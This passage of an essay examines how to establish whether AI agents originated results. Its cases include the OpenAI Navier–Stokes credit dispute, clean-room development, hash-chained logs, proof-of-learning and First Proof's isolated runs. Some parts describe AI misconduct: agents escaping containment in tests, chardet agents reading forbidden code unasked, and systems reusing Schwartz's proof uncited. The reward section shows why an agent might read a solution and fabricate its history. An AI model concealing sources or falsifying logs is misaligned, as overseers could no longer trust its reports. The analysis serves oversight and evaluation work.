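A completely different proof would rule out copying, but not other kinds of influence. A solver who learns that a smooth force can work may stop pursuing other approaches and then find a different way to construct such a force.

### Access during the run

The agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The pair published two days after the agents finished, so that copy should not have contained the pair's papers, but it could have contained those of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said the model had no live web access and that nobody looked at the pair's prompts.

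These denials concern particular events, so detailed logs could confirm or contradict them. Until outsiders see such logs, the denials rest on the word of a company with an obvious interest in the answer. TNW noted in September that no independent process had tested the competing accounts of the private conversations. It also reported Brown's statement that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations, and that no monitoring system had caught an earlier incident. OpenAI says it monitored this run, but a lack of alarms is weak evidence if the monitoring was not thorough.

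Logs of files and web pages would still not record what people said to one another. Gamburd notes that Terence Tao recalls Buckmaster explaining the main ideas of the pair's proof to him in a half-hour telephone call. The ideas were therefore short enough to spread by word of mouth, though nothing suggests that anyone passed them to OpenAI, which denies seeing the work "through any means".

### Data from earlier use

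OpenAI's denial of access is consistent with its admission about training data, because the drafts could have reached the model separately, through training.

OpenAI's terms may have allowed it to train on the drafts, depending on which products and plans the pair used and on their settings. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that, by default, OpenAI does not train on what enterprise customers enter, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out.

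An audit could rule this route out by showing that the drafts were never in the training data. But finding them there would not prove that they mattered, because the model might have reached the same proof without them. The auditor would have to search the data for the mathematics itself, because removing the users' identities makes their drafts harder to find by name.

Anthropic faced a similar complaint later that month. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher in Copenhagen, had shared unpublished work on certain enzymes with Claude and disputed the company's claim that Claude had made a discovery about them on its own. According to Gamburd, Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". This denial is stronger than OpenAI's because it covers training, but outsiders would need the same kind of evidence to verify it.

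The law may not give researchers a way to obtain that evidence. In November the law student Audrey Im wrote that the Navier–Stokes dispute might turn out to involve no misuse, but researchers may have no clear way to find out whether a company has used their unpublished work. Trade secret law generally requires them to show that someone misappropriated the secret, which is difficult without access to the company's records. Copyright protects the wording of a draft but not its ideas, and a company's terms may allow it to use what customers enter.

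### The rumour as a hint

Altman confirmed that OpenAI tried the problem because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem. The rumours were wrong, since the pair had solved the Euler problem instead. Willison sees a parallel in computer security, where hearing that a program has an undisclosed flaw may now be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it.

A more specific rumour gives a solver more information. Six Millennium problems remained open, and a solver could try to prove or disprove each one, which makes twelve targets. If all twelve seemed equally promising, a hint that identified the right one would provide about 3.6 bits (log₂ 12) on Gowers's measure. A rumour that named only the Navier–Stokes problem, without saying whether to prove or disprove it, would provide about 2.6 bits.

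OpenAI says it first set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, then moved them to Navier–Stokes because of their success with Euler. It also says that by 6 September the rumour had led it to believe the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. It does not say when the rumour first included Navier–Stokes. If that was before OpenAI moved the agents, the rumour may have influenced its choice of problem.

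The rumour may have mattered more by making an expensive search seem worthwhile. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. If, for example, a $5 million search has a 1% chance of success, the expected cost per solution is $500 million. If news of somebody else's success raises the chance to 50%, the expected cost falls to $10 million. A rumour containing no mathematics could have this effect, and the agents would still have originated their proof, just as Tartaglia originated his solution after hearing about Fior's.

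### What OpenAI disclosed later

After the dispute, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains that its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), a member, adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

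AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. For companies that continue, it recommends publishing results promptly and disclosing the model, the prompts and the computing power, according to Business Standard. The prompts could reveal hints people gave during a run, but none of the three disclosures would show whether a customer's drafts had been in the training data. Outsiders with access to the model could repeat the run without the rumour, but any influence from training would remain.

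In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. Business Standard reports that it also published summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on how many problems it had attempted. A summary can describe the route to a proof, but its writer chooses what to leave out. The statistics on attempts let readers judge how often the model succeeds, which a collection of successes alone would not show.

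The release shows that the model could answer hundreds of other open questions, which makes it more plausible that the model solved Navier–Stokes without the pair's drafts. But the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes effort. Success on much easier problems is weaker evidence of what the model could do unaided on Navier–Stokes.

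OpenAI has since disclosed less about another result. In late October it said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium problem, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it, Hindustan Times reports. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the proof with earlier work.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team had yet claimed to have confirmed that the result's Lean statement matches the official problem, and that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate the proof depends on. They cannot have copied the whole result from OpenAI's September proof, because that proof needs an outside force. But it had been public for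 ten weeks, so anyone asking where their new ideas came from will have to consider what they learned from it.

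## What can isolation and records of the work guarantee?

In the Navier–Stokes dispute, nobody could tell from the proof what OpenAI's agents had learned before they wrote it. Software companies and inventors have long expected similar accusations and prepare for them before starting work. A company may keep its programmers away from a competitor's code, and an inventor may keep a dated record of each day's work.

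### Clean rooms

Companies use clean-room development to make a program that behaves like a competitor's without copying its code. One team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does, including none of its code. A lawyer usually checks the specification. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a program from the specification alone. Phoenix Technologies used this method in the early 1980s to reproduce IBM's BIOS, the program that starts a personal computer. Phoenix stressed that its programmer had never worked with Intel microprocessors.

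Clean-room development suits copyright law, which forbids copying but allows a programmer to independently write the same lines as somebody else. It is no defence against a patent, because a patent's owner can stop even someone who invented the same thing independently from using it.

A single leak can ruin the defence. Atari Games tried and failed to work out how Nintendo's console blocked unauthorised game cartridges. It then obtained a copy of the blocking program from the US Copyright Office without authorisation, and in 1992 a federal appeals court held it liable for infringement.

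Isolation can also serve as an experiment. In the 1980s Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the instructions inside a microprocessor that carry out each command. NEC had not kept its engineers in a strict clean room, but for the trial, an engineer who had the hardware and neither company's microcode wrote a new version. Tech Monitor reported that NEC considered the result very similar to Intel's microcode, while Intel saw significant differences.

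The engineer's version helps show how much similarity to expect without copying. Suppose the probability of copying is 50% before the code is compared, and copied microcode has a 90% chance of resembling Intel's as closely as NEC's did. If independently written microcode has only a 5% chance of resembling it that closely, the resemblance raises the probability of copying to about 95%. If the hardware leaves so few ways to write the code that this chance is 60%, the probability of copying rises only to 60%. One engineer is a very small sample for estimating that chance, though it is better than a guess.

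In 1989 the judge, William Gray, ruled that NEC had not infringed. He accepted that the hardware could explain similarities in some routines. Intel had also forfeited its copyright because some of its licensees had distributed many chips without copyright notices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*.

NEC had argued that Intel's microcode was not original enough for copyright. Gray (1989), in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, replied that an original work "owes its origin to the author" and has at least a little creativity. This is partly a test of the work's history, but Gray did not ask Intel to prove that history. It was enough that nobody had produced evidence that Intel copied its microcode. The delivery firm could likewise believe an agent until evidence of copying appears, but it would then miss any copying that left no evidence.

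### Laboratory notebooks

Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if a rival applied sooner. Inventors therefore wrote in bound notebooks with numbered pages, dated and signed their entries, and asked a colleague who understood the work to sign as a witness. Courts wanted this evidence because an inventor could easily backdate an entry.

In November 1957 Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, described a laser in his notebook and had a notary stamp the pages. Charles Townes, a professor at Columbia, and Arthur Schawlow applied for a patent the next year, before Gould did. Gould lost the dispute that followed because he could not show that he had worked steadily on the idea before filing his own application. The stamp was good evidence of what he knew in November 1957. But he had spoken with Townes a few weeks earlier,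 and the notebook could not show which ideas, if any, came from their conversation.

A clean room limits what the solver can learn, while a notebook records what the solver did and when. A recipient who learns to explain a solution flawlessly still cannot produce a witnessed notebook page from before they received it. Both methods are therefore better evidence of origin than a test of what someone understands at the end, provided that no information about the solution leaks into the clean room and nobody has falsified the record.

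### Four guarantees for an AI agent

The delivery firm could try to establish four things about an agent's work, and each would leave something open.

| Guarantee | How the firm might provide it | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had no access to the solution while working | Run the agent on a new machine, without the engineer's files or the internet | The model may have learned the solution in training, or the instructions may contain a hint |
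| The model had no access to the solution in training | Use a model whose training ended before the solution existed, or search the training data | A search can miss a reworded solution, and the data may include the solution to a similar problem |
| The trajectory log is complete | Use a separate program to record every message, file, web page and tool call | The log does not show what the model remembered from training |
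| Nobody has altered the log | Publish fingerprints of the log while the agent works | The log may have been false or incomplete when the firm first saved it |

If the firm kept the solution out of both the agent's training data and its working environment, an agent that produced the solution would have originated it. Outsiders can check much of this with a complete log, but an agent's written reasoning may not show the real source of its answer. The log also has to cover earlier runs whose notes the agent could read. Otherwise, one agent could open the engineer's file and leave a summary for the next, whose own log would show no access to the file.

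Isolation is also hard to maintain, and in 2026 AI agents got past barriers meant to contain them in several tests.

### Fingerprints of files

A firm that keeps its own log could rewrite it later. To rule this out, the firm can publish a fingerprint of the log without revealing the log itself.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. One widely used function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can calculate its hash almost instantly, but no one knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

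Suppose the firm's agent finishes on 3 March and the firm prints the fingerprint of the algorithm and log in a newspaper. In June a rival publishes the same algorithm. The firm can now release its files, and anyone can check that their fingerprint matches the one in the newspaper. Until then, the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about how the algorithm works. Scientists once used anagrams for the same purpose. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of springs.

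Short answers need more protection. If someone published the fingerprint of 641, the factor Euler found, anybody could calculate the fingerprints of the first million numbers and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. A dishonest forecaster could also publish one fingerprint for "yes" and another for "no", then reveal only the file that turned out to be right. Readers therefore need to know how many fingerprints a person has published.

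For a log, each new fingerprint can depend on the one before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

Here H is the hash function, eₜ is entry number t in the log, and hₜ is the fingerprint after that entry. Changing entry 400 changes every fingerprint from 400 onwards. If the firm publishes the latest fingerprint every ten minutes, a forger has to invent a fake search at the pace of a real one. Publishing only a final fingerprint would let the forger rewrite the whole log at any time before then.

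A dated fingerprint shows that the firm had a file by a certain day, much as della Nave's notebook showed that del Ferro had the rule before Tartaglia. It does not show where the contents came from, since the firm's second agent could copy the algorithm from the engineer's file and publish a fingerprint of the copy the same day.

### Records of training

A log of the agent's work does not cover the model's training, which happens earlier and usually at another company. Jia and colleagues proposed a way to document training in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The company saves the model's weights as training proceeds, together with information about the data behind each change, signatures of that data and the training settings. A verifier can start from one saved set of weights, repeat the next step and compare the result with the record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the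 condition as

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where θᵢ stands for the weights before a step, xᵢ for the data used in it, g for the training rule, d for the distance between two sets of weights, and ε for the largest difference the verifier will tolerate. In a model with a single weight, the record might say that the weight was 2 and that a certain batch of data changed it to 1.6999. If the verifier repeats the step and gets 1.7, the difference is 0.0001. With a tolerance of 0.001, the step passes.

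Jia and colleagues wanted verification to take less work than the training itself, and one way to reduce the work is to check only some of the steps. If 100 steps in a record of 10,000 are false, a verifier who checks 100 steps at random will find at least one false step about 64% of the time.

Later research, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found that false records could pass the checks. One difficulty, demonstrated by Thudi and colleagues, is that different data can have almost the same effect on the weights. However, Suliman and colleagues found that existing forgeries of this kind are easy to detect.

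A training record can be correct at every step and still omit the engineer's file, if it begins with a model that someone had already trained on that file. The record therefore has to go back to the random starting weights, and someone still has to search all the training data for the solution, including paraphrases of it.

### First Proof's second batch

Mathematicians can avoid much of this difficulty by setting problems whose solutions nobody has published, as the organisers of First Proof did twice in the first half of 2026. In *First Proof* (2026), they said it was not yet clear how well AI systems could solve research-level questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop". Anyone could work on the first batch for a week. Participants ran their own systems, so nobody could verify that the systems had worked without human help.

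For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how they tried to keep the solutions secret and the work free of human help:

1. Mathematicians contributed problems they had solved in their own research, with proofs of at most eight pages that had never appeared online or in any public forum. They agreed not to discuss the problems with an AI system unless its provider kept no copy of the conversation, an arrangement called zero data retention. They also agreed not to work for AI companies until after September 2026.
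2. In April the contributors tried their problems on several leading models under zero data retention, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten that the organisers eventually used. The organisers dropped two other problems because results already in the literature led quickly to the answers.
3. Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran four AI systems on fresh cloud machines that they controlled. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no further instructions. It could contact the language models it relied on and fetch a limited range of material, such as research papers.
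4. About 30 experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. At least two experts read every solution.
5. The organisers published the systems' logs and solutions along with the contributors' proofs and the referees' reports.

The four systems produced 39 solutions instead of the expected 40 because of a technical fault. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that the editors judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading this as a score of 70%, because it combines the successes of four systems. Two other problems received a solution whose approach might work after major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

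Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in the first batch. This seems fair for human help during the runs. The secrecy of the solutions is slightly less certain, since it relied on contributors keeping their word and companies deleting what they said they would delete. To protect it, the organisers went without an advance test of the problems on GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI did not offer with zero data retention. Three of the four systems later relied on that model.

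Some solutions also gave evidence that no leak had occurred. One system proved a result about random processes by a new approach that impressed the referees and differed from the contributors' proof. A system that had obtained that proof would have had little need to find another.

Giving each system a clean machine was cheap. The cloud machines for all the runs cost less than $35 in total, while language model use cost between $117 and $4,799 per system. The organisers also needed ten new theorems and 30 experts, which the delivery firm could not realistically arrange every time it wanted an algorithm.

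### A withheld proof and its published neighbour

The second problem, which came from Richard Schwartz, showed what secrecy could not guarantee. Schwartz had recently proved a 1977 conjecture about Möbius bands, which are made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining the ends. He showed that the strip must be more than √3, or about 1.73, times as long as it is wide, because a shorter strip cannot make the twist without passing through itself. He had worked on the conjecture on and off for about four years.

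For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a surface made of triangles that must shrink along one edge and stretch along the other two. His theorem about paper did not apply to this surface, so no system could answer by citing it. Before the test, he wrote that a system would have to invent its own proof, or recognise that his earlier proof was relevant and translate its arguments. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years.

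Three of the four systems passed, all by translating Schwartz's earlier proof. Two of them never cited his paper, and the third cited it only as background for a different part of the argument. They even reused the letters B, T, D and H, which he had used to label parts of his construction. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author who submitted such a solution would be accused of plagiarism. The fourth system applied Schwartz's theorem directly, as though it covered the new surface, and the editors rejected its solution.

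The organisers had withheld the proof they asked for, and there is no sign that any system obtained it. But the reused letters show that systems drew on the proof Schwartz had already published. The letters do not show whether a system fetched the paper during the run or remembered it from training, though the published logs may help to answer this. One of the three solutions contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees, so that system may have originated part of its answer.

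When a system leaves fewer records of its work, even experts have to guess which earlier work it used. On the first problem, several referees noticed that two solutions resembled work by the mathematician Dan Turetsky without mentioning it. They wrote that the omission was serious if the system had encountered his work, which they thought reasonably likely because the problem and the title of his paper share keywords. Across the benchmark, the referees flagged missing or faulty citations in 23 of the 39 solutions.

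Publishing the solutions and logs made the benchmark easier to check but harder to reuse. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a later experiment in which AI agents looked for errors in the second-batch proofs. The agents could search the web, where the referees' reports were by then available, so the researchers blocked the First Proof website and the code-sharing site GitHub. They then examined a list of the sites the agents had visited.

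For its third batch, released in October, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of them and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, both with web search switched on. A web search cannot find an unpublished proof, so these runs relied on keeping the proofs secret rather than on isolating the systems. The same paper describes a test of another system, Ansatz, on the third batch. Ansatz's developers kept it offline and removed the contributors' statements about their solutions from the problem pages.

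### Clean-room software written by AI

Clean-room development used to take teams of engineers weeks or months, and Willison notes that coding agents can now do a version of it in hours. Some developers who use agents this way also call it clean-room development, but the language model may have trained on the program it is supposed never to have seen.

In February 2026 Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, an account of how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. Carlini reports that the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks for just under $20,000, and that the result could compile Linux, a large operating system. Carlini calls it a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access at any point.

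In the usual legal sense, the second team in a clean room has never seen the original. Switching off the internet guarantees only that the agents could not look up a compiler online while they worked. Public code is a common part of training data, and several well-known C compilers are public. The agents also used one of these, GCC, to find their mistakes. They compiled most of Linux with GCC and the remaining files with their own compiler, and if the system then failed, the fault had to lie in the remaining files. From this they could learn how GCC's output behaved without seeing GCC's own code, as they might from a specification. Chris Lattner, who has created several compilers and programming languages, reviewed the agents' code and called it a "competent textbook implementation", in a passage that Willison quotes. One would expect such an implementation from an agent that combined well-known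 methods, but Lattner's review does not show how much the agent remembered of any one compiler.

The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, imitated a clean room more closely. He wanted an emulator (a program that behaves like another machine) for the Z80, a processor used in many early home computers. One Claude session searched the web for documentation and wrote down the relevant facts. He then deleted that session and gave the notes to a new one, which had to write the emulator without using the internet. The new session took 20 to 30 minutes, and its emulator passed two demanding sets of tests. He then told other AI sessions that the code was probably stolen and asked them to find the source. They found no evidence of copying.

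Separating the sessions kept any code the first had come across out of the second's working text, but it could not separate their training, because both ran on Claude. To the suspicion that the model was simply reciting, antirez replies that the agent built the emulator in stages and fixed bugs along the way. He also notes that Anthropic's agents had particular trouble with the assembler, the part of a compiler system that produces the final machine instructions, which should have been easy if they had memorised one. These are good reasons to doubt that the agents reproduced whole programs from memory, but weaker reasons to think that they had no help from programs they had seen.

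### The chardet transcripts

The most detailed public record of such a project concerns chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006, adapting code from Mozilla. Its original licence, the LGPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same licence. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained the library since 2012, rewrote it with Claude in five days and released version 7 in March 2026 under the MIT licence, which has far fewer conditions. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, describes the long argument that followed about whether a language model can legitimately be used to remove a licence. According to *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026), Pilgrim objected that the rewrite was not a clean room because those responsible had "ample exposure" to the old code.

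Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, agrees that the process only approximated a clean room. He knew the old code well and wrote the specification. Claude, which wrote the new code, had seen the old library in training. When he asked it to describe the old design from memory, it gave a thorough account, but left out several components and invented names for states that had only numbers in the real code.

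Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old code, but the transcripts he published show that some of it reached Claude anyway. He blocked the first attempts to read it, but later pointed Claude to a few old files that were mainly or entirely his own work. In another session, agents working under Claude read a 567-line file from the old library without being asked. According to Blanchard, Claude had already finished the new detection engine by then, and he had saved it in the project's version history two days earlier. If so, the engine could not have borrowed from what the agents read. People can enter false dates in a version history, so a copy or fingerprint held by an outsider would make the order more certain.

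Blanchard also used JPlag, a program that detects copied code even when variables are renamed, to compare versions 6 and 7. Their average similarity was 0.04% and the highest was 1.3%, whereas most consecutive older versions were more than 80% alike. These figures support his claim that he did not carry over the old code. But the agents had read the 567-line file, which he could show from the transcripts he kept and not from the similarity figures.

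The finished code may be enough to settle a copyright question. Blanchard argues that American courts ask whether a new program is substantially similar to protected parts of the old one and do not require a clean room. Willison (2026) reproduces a comment in which Richard Fontana, a co-author of the third version of the LGPL, wrote that he saw no basis for requiring version 7 to use the LGPL. Blanchard says no court has yet ruled on a rewrite made with AI.

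A firm that had asked for a detector its agent devised by itself would judge the same evidence differently. A program can share no code with an earlier one and still take its method from it. Blanchard says that version 7 abandons the old architecture and uses techniques also found in detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM. Claude may have learned those techniques from any or all of these programs during training, and the transcripts can't show whether it did because they begin after training ended.

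## Should a goal ask for mastery and success on fresh problems instead?

The delivery firm could drop the words "by itself" from its goal. The agent could then read anything it has permission to open, including the engineer's file. Afterwards it would have to explain the algorithm and solve fresh problems without outside sources. A fresh problem is one whose solution the agent cannot have seen, and the examiner sets it only after the agent has finished studying. For example, the firm might set 20 loading problems with new vehicles and new restrictions, and require 18 correct answers.

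Under this goal, one fact about the past still matters, which is whether the agent solved the fresh problems without help. But the firm chooses when to set those problems and can watch the agent work on them, whereas it can't go back and watch what the agent did last month.

### Rewards on states and rewards on histories

Let h be the agent's whole history, including its training, and let s be its state once it has finished studying. We can write the old goal and the new one as rewards:

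R_origin(h) = 1 if the solution works and nothing in h gave it to the agent, and 0 otherwise

R_mastery(s) = 1 if an agent in state s explains the solution and solves at least k of n fresh problems, and 0 otherwise

Reinforcement learning trains agents by reward, and designers normally use a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a reward that may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. R_mastery fits this definition, but R_origin doesn't if the state leaves out what each agent read. The firm's two agents submit the same algorithm on machines that hold the same files, so a Markov reward for the submission would have to be the same for both.

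A Markov reward could still penalize an agent when it opens the engineer's file. This works if opening the file is always wrong, but not if that depends on what the agent did before. Suppose the engineer split the algorithm between two folders, and neither half is much use alone. The firm is equally happy with an agent that opens neither folder, only the first, or only the second, but it will not accept one that opens both. Let a and b be the rewards for opening each folder. To treat the three acceptable histories equally, the firm must set a = 0 and b = 0. But then opening both folders also earns a + b = 0.

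Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, where any Markov reward that makes the three acceptable ways of behaving equally good makes the unacceptable one just as good. They also consider a looser standard that lets the acceptable ways earn different amounts, as long as each earns more than the unacceptable one. The firm could meet this standard by deducting one point for each folder the agent reads, so that the four histories earn 0, −1, −1 and −2. But the agent would then lose a point for harmless reading.

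The firm can avoid this by recording in the state whether the agent has already opened a folder, and fining it only for opening the other one. A reward machine generalizes this approach, using a small set of memory states and rules for moving between them when certain events occur. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that finds mining equipment, collects gold or platinum, and is rewarded only when it reaches a market. The reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so the machine's state has to record which metal the agent collected. According to *RM-VLM* (2026), a reward that is not Markov over environment states becomes Markov over pairs of environment state and machine state.

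Recording history in the state therefore lets the reward depend on whether the agent originated a solution, but an agent that can edit the record can raise its own reward. The record also contains only what somebody arranged to detect. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), the reward machine changes state when the agent detects particular events in its environment. Opening a file is such an event, but recalling a solution from training is not. The firm could instead make the reward depend on the complete history, but Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn well from such a reward, since the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Ten possible actions at each of 50 steps give 10⁵⁰ histories.

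### What each goal rewards

If the firm rewards origination but cannot check it, it really rewards looking like an originator. Suppose that a reward is worth 1,000 machine-hours to an agent, and that an honest search costs 400 machine-hours and succeeds half the time. Searching then earns 500 − 400, or 100 machine-hours, on average. Reading the file and inventing a history costs only 10. If the firm catches a fraction d of the agents that do this and pays them nothing, they earn

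1,000(1 − d) − 10

on average. This is more than an honest search earns unless the firm catches at least 89% of them. A large fine would lower that figure, but it would also fall on originators whom the firm wrongly accused.

This problem can arise even if an agent doesn't calculate any of this, because training tends to strengthen whatever behavior earns a reward. A firm that uses the same unreliable check to choose among competing agents will also tend to choose those that hide their sources well.

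Under the mastery goal, an agent that read the file has nothing to gain by denying it. It can name the engineer, and the firm learns that the algorithm already existed, which may be useful. An agent still has an incentive to cheat by obtaining the answers to the fresh problems, but the firm now has to protect 20 answers for an hour instead of keeping every possible source away from the agent throughout its work.

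### Whether agents would still learn to discover

An agent that can read solutions and only has to explain them has no reason to learn to find solutions itself. Requiring success on fresh problems gives it a reason to, but only if it cannot solve them just by applying the method it studied.

Fior's thirty questions to Tartaglia, all on one type of cubic, would have been a poor test of discovery. The firm's 20 problems would have the same flaw if they differed only in the size of the vans. An agent could solve them all by running the engineer's algorithm and still be unable to devise a method for a new kind of problem, such as parcels that customers add while the van is on the road. To find out whether an agent can discover things, the firm has to set some problems for which the known method fails.

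Letting an agent study worked solutions may even help it learn to discover its own. If it solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, 64 attempts have about a 6% chance of producing at least one success for training to reinforce. If study raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance is 96%. The trainer could also have the agent try each problem before seeing the solution, since students tend to learn somewhat more this way.

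The objection does apply to a trainer who rewards the agent for the studied solution as well as for the fresh problems. Looking up an answer is the easiest way to earn the first reward, so training will reinforce looking answers up. A trainer who wants discovery should let the agent study but reward it only for what it can do afterwards.

### Making fresh problems

To get fresh problems, examiners can use unpublished ones (as First Proof does), alter familiar ones, or choose ones whose solutions appeared after the model's training ended. Altering familiar problems is the easiest. Tests such as SVAMP and GSM-Symbolic already do this by varying the wording or numbers of school arithmetic problems.

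*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) describes a test that takes problems a model has already solved, changes the numbers and recomputes the answers. A model that understood the original problem should usually solve the new version, while one that had memorised the answer should not.

Results vary a lot. *GeoLaux* (2025), a set of geometry problems, provides evidence against memorisation. It reports a trial in which an AI model changed the numbers in 159 problems and people checked its work. The tested models' scores did not change significantly, and the models almost never gave the answer to the original problem. The second finding is particularly useful because a model that gives the old answer to a new question has very probably remembered it, whereas a lower score can have many causes.

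*MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models examples of the new rules. The models went back to ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain, and weaker ones kept doing so even after many examples. This shows that old knowledge can interfere with applying new rules, but not that the models had seen the particular questions. People who have used ordinary arithmetic all their lives would probably make the same mistake.

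In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), researchers deleted the question from arithmetic problems, leaving only the facts. Models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did so in 36.61% of cases. The researchers suspect memorisation, partly because the models reasoned the same way on the problems they got right as they had on the originals. But a missing question is often easy to guess. Given only that a van holds 40 parcels and the driver has delivered 15, most people would work out that 25 remain.

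Even a trivial change to a problem can have some effect. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) added openings such as "That's a great question!" to arithmetic problems. On these, a model that had memorised its training examples too closely scored 1.7 points lower on average than a normally trained one. A gap this small would be little help in judging a single agent.

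A fall in scores is hard to interpret because, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out, new numbers also change the mathematical constraints. For example, to solve the cubic equation x³ = 9x + 28, the rule requires two numbers whose sum is 28 and whose product is 27. These are 27 and 1, their cube roots are 3 and 1, and the solution is 3 + 1 = 4. Changing 28 to 10 gives the equation that Cardano sent to Tartaglia, in which the same rule leads to the square root of −2. A solver who managed the first equation and failed the second might still have understood the rule.

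The examiner can allow for this by testing a comparison group that has never seen the originals. If an agent's score falls from 90% on the originals to 70% on the fresh problems, while the comparison group's falls from 75% to 70%, greater difficulty explains about five points of the agent's fall. The other 15 may be due to familiarity with the originals. For an AI agent, the comparison could be an otherwise similar model whose training ended before the originals appeared, though such a model is not always available.

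*ReverseMath* (2026) describes a way to change a problem by hiding one of its numbers, supplying the original answer, and asking for the hidden number. A computer can check the result, so the method can produce many problems. But the reversed problem may be much easier than the original. Solving x³ + 6x = 20 requires Tartaglia's rule, while finding the missing coefficient in x³ + ?x = 20 when x is 2 requires only (20 − 8)/2 = 6.

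### How many problems are enough

An agent that solves 18 of 20 fresh problems scores 90%, but its true success rate on such problems could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68%, the agent would solve 18 or more only about one time in 40. If it were 99%, the agent would solve 18 or fewer about as rarely.

Solving all 20 would give an interval from 83% to 100%, while solving 90 of 100 would give a narrower one, from 82% to 95%. The firm can also work out how often agents of different ability would pass a test that requires solving 18 of 20 problems.

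| True success rate | Chance of solving at least 18 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 92% |

The test rejects most agents with a true success rate of 70%, but also about a third of those with a rate of 90%. Retakes make it easier to pass by luck. An agent with a true rate of 80% has a 68% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the firm should limit attempts and use new problems each time.

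These figures assume the problems are independent. If the 20 problems come in four groups of five, and a single insight solves a whole group, then the test effectively has only four problems. An agent that solved all of them could have a true success rate as low as 40%. The firm therefore gains more by varying its problems than by setting many similar ones.

### Open problems

An open problem is fresh in a stronger sense, because nobody has published a solution that the agent could have read. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, even lets models search the web while they work on its set of open problems, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026). Solving one is good evidence of discovery, unless somebody had already solved it in unpublished work or in work that Epoch AI missed.

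This exception matters for obscure problems, as the Aletheia trial showed. The answer to one of its Erdős problems was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had answered one of Erdős's questions. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had also found the apparently new solutions years ago but never published them because they seemed unimportant. An unsolved problem that many experts have worked on is safer, since a solution would have attracted attention.

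Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses problems of this sort. From the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting. He also required that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He acknowledges that the choice is subjective. Seven of the problems concern the same kind of set, so one insight might help with several.

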